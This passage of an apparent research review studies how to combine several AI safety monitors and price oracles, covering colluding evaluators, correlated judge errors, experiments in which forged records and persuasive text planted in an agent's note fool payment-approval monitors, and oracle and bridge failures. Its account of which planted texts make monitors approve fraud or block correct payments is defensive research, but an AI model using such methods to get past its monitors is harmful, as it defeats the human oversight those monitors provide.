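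Seven colluders were still a minority of the 15 evaluators. The geometric median can fail in this way because the colluders all pull it toward exactly the same point. The eight honest evaluators pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel each other out, so their combined pull can be weaker than that of the colluders.

An ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores would have resisted the corruption, giving the two best answers, both correct, 66 points out of 100 and the corrupted answer 39. When most evaluators are honest, the median stays within the range of their scores, and here every honest evaluator gave the two best answers at least 66 and the corrupted answer at most 39. For a gateway that needs a single danger score, this favors adding up each monitor's scores first and then taking the median across monitors.

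The example also worked because the corrupted answer was obviously bad. Honest evaluators gave another incorrect answer about 80 points on average, close to the scores of some correct answers. Jo and Park identify the evaluators' reliability as a problem for future work, and no rule for combining their scores would fix it.

Colluders can also exploit ties. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found an example in their own system, in which ten agents check claims against evidence. Eight honest agents split five to three in favor of "insufficient evidence". Two corrupted agents then voted "supported", which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule chose "supported". Winning without the tie-break would have required a third corrupted agent. Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by requiring a margin of at least one vote.

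Their other results suggest that robust averaging works poorly on free text. They converted agents' written reasons into numerical vectors and accepted those that lay close together. Honest agents' reasons varied so much that a radius wide enough to accept most of them also accepted 90% of the more carefully disguised attacks. This was a pilot with only 40 attacks on ten tasks. A stricter output format reduced the differences among honest agents twentyfold, so operators who want to compare monitors should ask for short, structured verdicts.

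### Errors that honest judges share

All these rules rely on the honest members to outvote the corrupted ones, and that fails if the honest members make the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment on this problem in software, using 27 versions of one program that students had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

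*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When the only possible verdicts are safe and unsafe, two monitors that are both wrong about an output always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same outputs.

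Researchers measure this with the correlation ρ between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For a panel of K judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective panel size is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

The formula compares variances. If one judge's errors have variance v, the average of K independent judges has variance v/K. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, which is equivalent to having fewer independent judges. With ρ = 0.39, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and nine are equivalent to 2.2. At this correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or about 2.6, independent judges.

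Three studies tested panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two replies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
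| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three on safety data | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

RoPoLL's judges fit the same pattern, though one of the paper's measures overstates the problem. The judges' raw scores correlated at 0.49 to 0.71, but good judges' scores should correlate, because they all follow the real quality of the replies. A better measure is whether two judges tend to be close to the right scores on the same replies. That correlation was 0.45 to 0.53, which makes three judges about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. In the same experiments, accuracy improved sharply from one judge to three, and a fourth added little.

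Kohli's results show how much this reduces accuracy. If the nine judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap.

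Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included many items that divided them. But the panel's effective size was also only 2.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies, where the panel was much more accurate.

### Choosing different judges

Using judges from different providers did not reliably make their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, strong models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the weaker judges hardly changed the correlation. *SynthAVE* did find a benefit,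 with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

The safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of paired replies with human preferences. On this data, the three strong models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A majority vote can be less accurate than the average judge when two of the three judges are often wrong together while the third is right.

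Mixing strong and weak models made panels more diverse. On RewardBench, the errors of strong judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight judges. On the safety data, adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the panel's effective size from 2.0 to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%. But weak judges can be too inaccurate to help even when they err independently. On RewardBench, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

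The effective size is a poor guide to how often a panel will be wrong. It describes the variance of the panel's average error, whereas the gateway's miss rate depends on how many monitors miss the same output. Hossain and colleagues found that if errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

### What the correlations imply for five monitors

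The measured correlations do narrow the range left open by the threshold bound. In the earlier example, four honest monitors each miss 2% of unsafe outputs, a fifth is corrupted and approves everything, and the gateway needs three flags to block. An unsafe output then passes if at least two honest monitors miss it. As He and Yu showed, correlations between pairs don't determine how a whole group errs, so each one allows a range of miss rates:

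| Average correlation of misses | Lowest possible group miss rate | Highest possible group miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.39 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.56 | 1.1% | 3.3% |

If misses were independent, the panel's miss rate would be 0.23%. Even the lowest value in the table is about twice that, and the upper ends of the ranges are close to the threshold bound of 4%. All three ranges include 2%, the miss rate of a single honest monitor. With correlations like these, an operator can't assume that the panel of five is safer than one uncorrupted monitor.

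The calculation uses correlations measured on judges that were wrong on roughly 8% to 40% of items, in studies that counted all errors together. Misses on unsafe outputs might coincide more or less often than those errors did. An operator can test this by planting known attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, a monitor with a 2% miss rate would miss about 20. Two such monitors would both miss between five and eleven of the same attacks at these correlations, compared with fewer than one if their misses were independent. A simpler test is to measure the share of planted attacks that at least two honest monitors miss, which is the group's miss rate with one monitor corrupted.

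## Experiments that attack what approval monitors read

Most of the judges in those experiments were not under attack. An attacker who controls what monitors read may cause joint mistakes that never appear on ordinary data. Zanolini therefore attacked a pool of payment monitors in many ways and recorded which monitors made mistakes together.

Companies face this kind of attack with or without AI. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a forged or hijacked email to redirect a payment. The FBI puts 2025 losses from it at $3 billion. It advises using a second channel to verify any request to change account details. Zanolini's experiments test a version of that advice on AI monitors.

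### Twelve monitors on three sources

In each test, an AI agent proposes to pay a fictional supplier and attaches a note justifying the payment. The correct account and amount appear in three sources: the invoice email, the company's vendor record and the supplier's web portal. A payment is correct only if its account and amount match the true ones, so every verdict is either right or wrong.

There are twelve monitors, one for each pairing of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with the three sources. All twelve read the proposed payment and the agent's note, but each reads only its own source. An attacker can tamper with a source, which affects four monitors, or plant text in the note, which affects all twelve. Some attacks did both.

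The pilot tested 54 attack conditions for each of two goals, getting frauds approved and getting correct payments blocked. Each combination of condition and goal ran on 20 payments. Adding 40 unattacked payments gives a total of 2,200 items. Zanolini counted a monitor as fooled by an attack if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

The pilot's plan, fixed in advance, assumed a single list of the sets of monitors that could fail together. Two sets on the measured list together included all twelve monitors. In the classical theory, this means that no rule is both safe and live, so the study stopped there, as the plan required. But the attacks that got frauds approved had fooled quite different groups of monitors from the attacks that blocked correct payments. Because Zanolini noticed this only after seeing the data, the confirmation study pre-registered it as predictions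 and tested them on new payments with new attacks. This study had 6,560 items, with 40 payments for each attack and goal.

### Approving fraud and blocking good payments

In the confirmation experiment, every attack that reliably got frauds approved worked by tampering with a source, and it fooled only monitors that read that source. On 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud items, the monitors that approved, if any, all read the same source. Tampering could work without a forged record. In the pilot, a notice planted in a source, saying that the supplier's account had changed, fooled the Llama and Qwen monitors that read the source almost half the time, the Gemma monitors a third of the time and the Ministral monitors 1% of the time.

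The agent's note almost never got a fraud approved. Even in preliminary trials, the most successful note got only 8.3% of frauds past the model it targeted.

The design guarantees part of this result, since a monitor can't be fooled by a source it doesn't read. The new finding is that the note couldn't fool monitors the way a forged source did, even though every monitor reads it. A monitor that compares account numbers with a record has evidence against the note's claims.

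Getting monitors to block correct payments was much easier than getting them to approve fraudulent ones. Notes did this whichever source the monitors read, and the largest groups fooled this way had eight to ten members. The result depended mainly on the model. All 38 blocking texts aimed at one or two models made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments. The same was true of 17 texts for Qwen, nine for Llama and none for Gemma, and it made little difference which model a text was aimed at. Blocking is plausibly easier because any suspicion is enough to block a payment, whereas a monitor must overlook a visible mismatch to approve a fraud.

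Zanolini also hid the note from a copy of the twelve monitors. The most effective blocking text then made a model reject only 6.7% of correct payments. This shows only that the texts reached the models through the note, not that the models can resist such texts.

Later runs, which were not pre-registered, replayed 340 of the pilot's items on larger models. No note got a fraud approved by any of them. Blocking varied widely:

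| Model | Correct payments it blocked when a note told it to |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% |

Model size was a poor guide to how often a model obeyed, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than Gemma 4 E4B and obeyed far more often. A strong model also gave no protection against forged records. Across all 2,040 of their verdicts, Opus and Astra were wrong whenever the record they read was forged and right otherwise.

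The zero counts are only for attacks written for the small models. Attacks tailored to Opus did not get any fraud approved in 640 verdicts, but they got correct payments blocked in 11 of another 640. All 11 involved one line in the invoice email that looked like a trace of tampering but gave no instruction. In a follow-up test, that line made Opus reject 30% of correct payments, while a neutral line made it reject none. Neither line affected Astra, Argon or DeepSeek. Opus's caution is reasonable, but an attacker could use it to hold up payments.

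Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, they planted instructions in one of five documents about a payment. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them every time, as did GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only Claude Opus 4.8 resisted. These models had to extract the payment details from each document, whereas Zanolini's had to check a finished proposal, and the planted texts also differed. A perfect score against one set of attacks is evidently a poor guide to how a model will handle another.

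### Counting sources instead of votes

Forging one source can produce four approvals for a fraud, so a rule that counts votes must require at least five. But the strongest blocking attacks left only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, so no simple count can both stop the fraud and approve the correct payment under these attacks.

Zanolini's alternative is the two-source rule that the theory suggested, which pays only if the approvers read at least two different sources between them.

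To compare rules at about the same level of safety, Zanolini used half of the attacks to choose each rule's settings. The chosen settings blocked as few correct payments as possible while approving at most 1% of frauds. These are the results on the other half:

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each monitor's accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
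| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

The two-source rule beat the weighted vote, the best of the vote counts, by 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 9.8. Zanolini also ran four tests with attacks aimed at a model whose attacks had not been used to choose the settings. The advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and in three of the four tests it was below the five-point minimum that the plan had set for a practical difference.

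These rates are averages over many attacks, but an attacker would pick the most damaging one. Zanolini simulated this by choosing the most damaging attack for each rule on half of the payments and testing it on the other half. The chosen attack blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under a majority vote. No frauds passed under any of the three rules.

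The two-source rule depends heavily on monitors rarely approving a fraud by mistake. Once an attacker has forged a source and fooled its four readers, a single approval from the other eight monitors releases the payment. If each of those eight misses 2% of frauds, as in the earlier examples, up to 16% of such frauds could pass, or 15% if the misses are independent. With only one monitor per source, at most 4% could pass. Adding monitors to each source therefore helps correct payments get through but weakens the protection against fraud.

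Zanolini's monitors almost never made that mistake, partly because Zanolini rewrote their instructions before running any attacks. Under the original wording, Llama approved six of 20 obvious frauds when it read the vendor record. After the rewrite, the monitors approved none of the 20. A stricter rule, which requires at least two approvals from outside any single source, let no frauds through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

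Counting sources also helps only if some monitors resist persuasion and others don't. With monitors built on Opus and Astra, which ignored the notes, neither counting sources nor taking a plain majority produced an error. With three DeepSeek monitors, one for each source, even the best rule that kept frauds out blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because a note that persuaded one monitor usually persuaded all three.

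### The prediction that failed

Zanolini had also predicted that some rule over the twelve monitors would be both safe and live against every measured attack. This prediction, the study's central theoretical claim, failed. One note, aimed at Gemma, made ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments. The two that still approved them, one running Qwen and one running Gemma, both read the invoice email.

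A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, and no rule can distinguish the two cases because the votes are identical. Under the study's plan, this outcome would make the empirical part a negative result, and Zanolini reports it as one.

In practice the note did less damage to the two-source rule than the theory suggests, because the theory treats a monitor that is fooled at least half the time as always fooled. The note made Llama reject nearly every payment, but it fooled most of the other monitors only 50% to 65% of the time. If the monitors erred independently, all eight readers of the vendor record and the portal would reject the same payment only 3% to 8% of the time. A different attack did the most damage to the two-source rule, blocking 10% of payments.

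Still, the failure matters for anyone who wants a guarantee instead of a good average, because an attacker needs only one note that works more consistently. The list of fooled groups was also incomplete. When Zanolini replayed the pilot's notes on new payments, one fooled all nine monitors running Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, a combination that no attack in the confirmation had produced. The two-source rule still held because the three Llama monitors covered all three sources.

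### A monitor that can't be persuaded

The plan also included a second pool with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record. It doesn't read the agent's note, so the note can't affect its decision. When the note aimed at Gemma misleads the same ten monitors, the engine and the two invoice readers approve correct payments. These payments then have approvals from two sources and go through.

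With the engine among the monitors, the condition for a safe and live rule held against every measured attack and in every random resample of the data. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count. Twelve models can outvote the engine when monitors vote, but under the two-source rule the engine's approval can supply the second source a payment needs.

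But anyone who forges the vendor record fools the engine too. If an attacker can forge one record and also persuade every language model to block, an operator would need three rule engines reading three independent records, so that two still approve correct payments. Zanolini concedes that the language models would then be unnecessary for this task. They are needed for checks that a rule engine can't do, such as finding an amount in an ordinary email or noticing that a payment is a duplicate even though it matches every record.

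Fixed rules can also be too rigid. Pandey and colleagues tested a policy monitor with a list of approved vendors, a list of known accounts and a cap on the amount. It refused every legitimate payee that wasn't already on the list, and up to 18% of attacks still succeeded by staying within the policy.

The paper's method reads each of five sources separately and pays if at most one disagrees. It made no fraudulent payments in 54 attacks on each of five models and refused to decide in at most 6% of cases. When a model read all five documents together, the four models that had followed the planted instructions made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks.

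### What predicts joint failure

Zanolini measured how often each of the 66 pairs of monitors failed together under attack, then looked for something that could have predicted it. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a predictor put the pairs in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that it was no help in ordering them.

| Predictor | Pilot | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The two monitors read the same source | 0.75 | 0.70 |
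| They share a source or a model | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| They run the same model | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| They make the same errors on unattacked payments | 0.14 | −0.11 |

An operator who tested these monitors on ordinary payments would have learned almost nothing about which ones an attacker could fool together. The error correlations Hossain and colleagues measured on unattacked data don't show this either.

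The table probably exaggerates the contrast. The monitors made very few errors on unattacked payments, so there was little data for estimating a correlation. Many of the attacks also tampered with a source, which favors the first predictor. A shared source doesn't explain the worst blocking attacks, which fooled monitors reading each of the three sources. An operator can see which monitors share a source from the system's design, but has to test each model to learn whether notes can persuade it.

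### Where the evidence runs out

The two-source rule needs sources that one attacker can't corrupt together, and these are often missing. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists. About 25% appeared to have two or more independent authorities behind the listing, and 15% had three or more. Of the 450 software packages they checked from the npm registry, about 16% seemed to have three independent records of where the code came from, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, so no package had three independent ones. A gateway with two sources can refuse when they disagree, but it needs a third to pay correctly after someone has forged one.

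Zanolini is the sole author, and the numbers come from one synthetic task, with few attackers and, in the main study, only four small models. They are observed frequencies, not coverage guarantees. The 0.9% would change with a different mix of attacks, and the study has no procedure for keeping it near a target.

The study also did not test drift, since the small models stayed fixed throughout. One side experiment suggests that drift could matter a lot. When Zanolini switched on DeepSeek's reasoning mode, successes for persuasive notes fell from 14 in 39 attempts to none. But planted notices of a changed account, which had got frauds approved in four of 15 attempts, now succeeded in all 15. The samples are small, but an operator who had made this change would have needed new lists of which monitors can fail together.

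### When every monitor reads the same text

Monitors can check a payment against records, but no record settles whether a reply is cruel or would help someone build a weapon. All the monitors that judge the reply read the same text, so they have only one source instead of Zanolini's three, and the two-source rule would block everything.

The asymmetry between approving and blocking might also disappear. Notes failed to get frauds approved when the monitors could compare account numbers, but monitors judging harm have nothing so definite to check a persuasive text against. Zanolini cites reports from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that such texts made monitors of coding agents let harmful actions pass, and also worked on monitors they weren't aimed at. Approvals of unsafe outputs could then spread across models, as the blocking errors did here. Hiding the attacker's text wouldn't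 help, because the monitors have to judge that text.

The internal state of the model that writes the output may be the nearest thing to a second source. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of harmful content in the activations a model computes as it writes. The probes average their scores over successive words or word fragments so that one odd score doesn't trigger a block.

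Probes pick up more than the wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 88% to 93% of the time on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The best classifier that used only the text did so 73% of the time. On another benchmark, however, the probes at their default cut-off flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The activations that probes use also depend on the same text that the other monitors read, so one attack might fool both probes and text monitors. An operator would have to attack them together, as Zanolini did with payment monitors, to find out how often that happens.

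Some judgements can be split so that part of each can be checked. Zanolini suggests testing the method next on code changes, which monitors could compare with tests and a specification, and on access requests, which they could compare with personnel records. For an email, one monitor could check the recipient against a customer file and another could check the attachments against a register of confidential documents. Monitors that all read the same words would still have to judge whether the email is threatening.

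## The record of deployed oracles and AI monitors

Oracles have handled real money for years, and many of their failures are publicly documented in detail. AI developers also run several monitors on live traffic but publish less about how those monitors fail, so this section uses the oracle record to suggest how voting rules might work in practice. In most of the cases below, the system failed for some reason other than having more corrupted members than it was designed to tolerate.

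### How Chainlink combines reports

Chainlink is one of the largest oracle networks. Its *ETH / USD* page, which covers its ether price on Ethereum, lists 31 node operators, including a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary and several companies whose business is running blockchain servers. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a group agrees on a price. The protocol allows at most 31 nodes and tolerates faults in fewer than a third of them, so with K = 31 nodes it tolerates up to β = 10 faulty ones.

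In each round, one node acts as leader and asks the others for the current price. Each node signs its answer and sends it back. The leader forwards the answers to everyone, and each node works out the median for itself. The nodes then agree on the result and sign a report, which goes to a contract on the blockchain. With 31 nodes, the protocol needs these numbers:

| Step | Nodes needed | What the number guarantees |
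|---|---|---|
| Prices that go into the median | 21 | At most 10 are false, so the median lies within the range of honest prices |
| Agreement on the result | 21 | Any two groups of 21 share at least 11 nodes, so at least one shared node is honest |
| Signatures on the report | 11 | At least one honest node signed it |

A leader that produces nothing for a set time, two seconds in the paper's example settings, loses the role to another node.

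A contract that collected all 31 prices itself could tolerate 15 corrupted nodes under the 2β + 1 rule for a trusted gateway, but each price would need its own transaction. Chainlink's *Offchain Reporting* cites lower fees as a main reason for sending one joint report instead. An operator of AI monitors doesn't pay these fees, so it can keep the higher tolerance for corrupted monitors.

If ten nodes are corrupted and others crash, the protocol may stop publishing, but it must not publish a result that breaks its rules. The median lies between honest prices, but the protocol doesn't limit how often honest prices are wrong, so it gives no error rate. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on faulty nodes also doesn't cover a software error that takes down the whole network at once. This is a real possibility because all the nodes run the same module for collecting and combining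 prices.

### Two bad prices out of eleven

Pyth Network gets its prices from trading firms and other market participants, which it calls publishers. Each publisher sends a price and a confidence interval, its estimate of how far off that price might be. On 20 September 2021, Pyth's bitcoin price dropped below $40,000 several times in two minutes and went as low as $5,402. Some programs that relied on it liquidated their users, selling collateral to cover loans that no longer looked safe.

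Pyth Network's *Root Cause Analysis Report* (2021) traces the error to two of the 11 publishers, which both sent prices close to zero. Pyth stores a price as a whole number and a power of ten, and the two got the conversion wrong in different ways. One sent a decimal number to a program that takes whole numbers, and the program turned it into 0. The other used the wrong power of ten, which made its price a hundred million times too small.

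Two bad prices out of 11 did harm because Pyth used a weighted median, whereas a plain median of 11 prices tolerates five bad ones. Pyth gave a publisher more weight if its confidence interval was narrow and if its price was close to at least one other publisher's. It measured the intervals in dollars, so an interval of plus or minus $1 counted the same on a price of $1 as on a price of $100, and prices near zero tend to have very small intervals. The two bad prices were also close to each other, so neither looked like an outlier. To control a weighted median of 11 publishers, two of them need half the total weight, which means each must have, on average, 4.5 times the average weight of the other nine.

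Confidence-weighted voting among AI judges has the same weakness, and here it did damage even though no judge lied. The outlier check failed because it tested only whether a vote had one close neighbor, so it accepted any two judges that made the same mistake. It would accept two colluding monitors for the same reason.

The system published the $5,402 price with a warning, a confidence interval of $21,623, which was four times the price (Fortune, 2021). Programs could have checked the interval and refused to act, but some used only the price. Pyth's developers responded by basing the weights on relative differences in price and urging users to check the interval.

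According to Pyth Network's *How Pyth Works*, Pyth's current service is Pyth Pro, and the company is shutting down Pythnet, the blockchain on which an older service combined prices. Pyth Pro calculates its confidence interval from the spread of publishers' quotes. It pools every publisher's price, highest buying offer and lowest selling offer, according to Pyth Network's *Understanding Price Data*. The interval is the larger of the distances from the median price to the pool's 25th and 75th percentiles.

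With 11 publishers, the pool has 33 numbers. Two publishers stuck at zero supply six of them, which is too few to move the 25th percentile far. Three supply nine, and the 25th percentile drops to zero, so the interval becomes as wide as the price. The median stays about right until six publishers are wrong, so with three to five faulty publishers, the very wide interval gives a clear warning while the price is still accurate enough. A gateway for AI monitors could similarly send an output to a person well before the corrupted monitors could decide the vote. Pyth still labels the field experimental, and the interval would stay narrow if all the publishers made the same error.

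### Estimating joint failures

Pyth has also tried to calculate how often its publishers fail together, which few users of the theorems have attempted. Pyth Network's *Reliability and Security for Market Data Oracles* sets two conditions for launching a feed. The feed must be offline less than 1% of the time, and its chance of publishing a wrong price must be below 0.001%. Measuring such a low error rate directly would take an enormous sample, so Pyth estimates it from a model.

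Suppose a feed has three publishers, each online 99% of the time and accurate 99.9% of the time when online. The feed is wrong when at least two are wrong at once. If they err independently, this happens about 0.0003% of the time. (Pyth's post gives 0.0039%, which doesn't follow from these inputs.) If two of the publishers share infrastructure and a pricing method, so that they always fail together, the rate is 0.098%, which is more than 300 times the independent rate and almost 100 times Pyth's limit.

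Ignoring correlation can also make a feed look worse than it is. A Pyth feed needs three publishers online, and the test feed for a token called ONE had exactly three, two of which were online only about 22% of the time. If they had gone offline independently, all three would have been online together about 5% of the time. The actual figure was 21.8%, because those two were almost always offline together. The feed met Pyth's conditions only after it had grown to six publishers.

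The model includes three kinds of failure: an exchange that several publishers rely on may report a false price, a publisher's own software may have a bug, and shared infrastructure may go down. Pyth uses an archive of past prices to estimate how often each happens. It assigns two publishers to the same infrastructure group if the correlation between their outages is above a threshold such as 0.2.

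An operator could build much the same model for AI monitors, with base models and evidence sources in place of exchanges and infrastructure. It would inherit a flaw in how Pyth measures accuracy. Pyth counts a publisher as inaccurate when its price is more than 10% away from the combined price. If most publishers make the same mistake, the combined price is wrong too, and the honest minority is recorded as inaccurate. An operator can avoid this problem by testing AI monitors on planted attacks, because the correct answer is already known.

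### A feed that stopped

In May 2022 the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed. On 12 May Chainlink's LUNA feed reached a preset minimum, and Chainlink suspended it, leaving the last price at $0.107. The lending service Venus kept accepting LUNA as collateral at that price. According to Venus Protocol, its team noticed the problem four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01, and paused all lending about two hours after that.

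By then two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA, according to a Venus statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. The deposit was worth over $24 million at the frozen price and $2.3 million at the market price, and the accounts had borrowed about $13.5 million against it. Venus later put its shortfall at about $14.2 million. Another lender, Blizz Finance, lost around $8.3 million because of the same frozen price, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*.

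This loss came from a program that kept using an old result after the voting had stopped. Nothing in Venus's account suggests that any node lied. The theorems on votes don't cover this failure, because they apply only to votes that take place. Venus's remedy was to raise an alarm when a feed stops updating or strays too far from the market price, switch to a backup feed, and pause the market if there is no backup. For AI monitors, the equivalent is He and Yu's rule that measured budgets expire.

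A protective setting can also cause a loss by itself. On 10 March 2026 the lender Aave wrongly liquidated about $26 million belonging to 34 accounts. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that a ratio in Aave's risk oracle didn't match the timestamp stored with it. The liquidations are the oracle equivalent of a monitor's false block, since the customers had done nothing wrong. Aave promised to compensate them.

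### One fault behind many signatures

Two losses of about $300 million each in 2026 involved systems that approve transfers. These systems are more like AI approval monitors than price feeds are, because each member checks a proposed action and decides whether to sign it.

The first system, Liquid, issues tokens backed by bitcoin in a shared wallet. Withdrawals require signatures from 11 of Liquid's 15 members. In September 2026 hackers took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth around $320 million, without compromising any member's signing key, as Narula (2026) explained the next day. The members checked that each withdrawal destroyed the right number of tokens and went to an authorised address. Both checks passed, but the hackers had created the tokens with no bitcoin to back them.

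Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so the software has to check that none of them is negative. Without that check, someone could split 10 tokens into 4,010 and −4,000, throw away the negative part, and keep the rest. The check is slow, so the software stored its results for reuse. A bug in the stored results let the hackers get around the check.

Liquid was less safe than its signature requirement suggests. Ten corrupted members can't approve a withdrawal alone, but a single bug was enough to obtain 11 honest signatures, so the structural cut, in He and Yu's terms, was 1. Narula argues that even 100,000 members would not have made a meaningful difference. Some members apparently ran older software without the bug, and the network split over the false transaction. The difference in software therefore exposed the fault, but too few members had the older version to stop the withdrawals.

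The hackers returned 3,400 of the bitcoin. SideSwap, the service that had passed the bitcoin on to them, had no limit on the size or speed of withdrawals and later acknowledged that it should have had one. Such a limit doesn't depend on the signers being right, so AI operators could also cap what an agent may spend or send in a day.

The second system was KelpDAO's bridge, which releases tokens on one blockchain after a verifier confirms a matching transaction on another. On 18 April 2026, attackers used a forged confirmation to steal about $292 million in tokens. The Block's *LayerZero says North Korea's Lazarus likely behind Kelp DAO exploit* called it the largest theft from decentralised finance so far that year.

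The bridge had one verifier, which LayerZero Labs operated. That verifier is a committee of servers that sign together, but the servers relied on the same few sources for what had happened on the other blockchain. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how the attackers took control of two internal sources and overloaded the external one until it stopped responding. The signing service then fell back on the two compromised sources. As in Zanolini's experiments, the number of signers mattered less than the number of sources they read.

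The fallback made the attack easier. If a system continues with whatever sources remain, an attacker can control the result by disabling the honest ones. In a vote with a fixed threshold, a missing source counts as a missing approval, so the attacker gains only delay by disabling it. AI gateways should keep the threshold fixed and treat a monitor that times out as a missing approval.

LayerZero reports that KelpDAO once required two verifiers to agree but later reduced the number to one. OpenZeppelin points out that single-verifier setups were common and appeared in default reference materials. If KelpDAO had still required two, the attackers would have had to deceive both, though either verifier could have blocked every transfer. A bridge holding hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to accept the risk of blocked transfers. LayerZero now refuses to be anyone's only verifier.

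### Too few sources, or a broken gateway

Two sources are also too few for a price, because the median of two numbers is their average and one false number can move it anywhere. In September 2026 someone exploited this weakness to borrow about $3.5 million from the lender Nostra. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reconstructs the attack, largely from researchers' posts on X. The attacker set up a small market for Nostra's own token and pushed up the price there. Nostra's oracle blended that price with a normal one and overvalued the token by a factor of about 8,300, so the loan was backed by collateral that, by one estimate, was worth $421.

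An oracle that required the two sources to agree would have returned no price, as ACon² does when the intervals don't overlap. Nostra could then have refused the loan.

The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* reports that a flaw in the program that verifies price updates let an attacker submit an invented price for a token called SAUCE and borrow about $9 million. The attacker didn't have to corrupt a feed, because the flaw was in the program that did the gateway's job. Every bound in the earlier sections assumes that the gateway applies the rule correctly, and none of them gives the probability that it will.

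### Disputes about the question itself

A price can be checked against a market, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, often need someone to judge the outcome. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether the betting site Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch. The question went to a vote on a blockchain, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

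Everyone could see what Polymarket had done, so more or better data would not have ended the dispute. Honest voters could still have split, and a corrupted minority could have decided the result. Many questions for AI monitors also depend on interpretation, such as whether a reply is harmful under the operator's policy. If two careful reviewers read that policy differently, there is no single miss rate to guarantee. Writing more precise rules may then help more than adding monitors.

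### Classifiers in production

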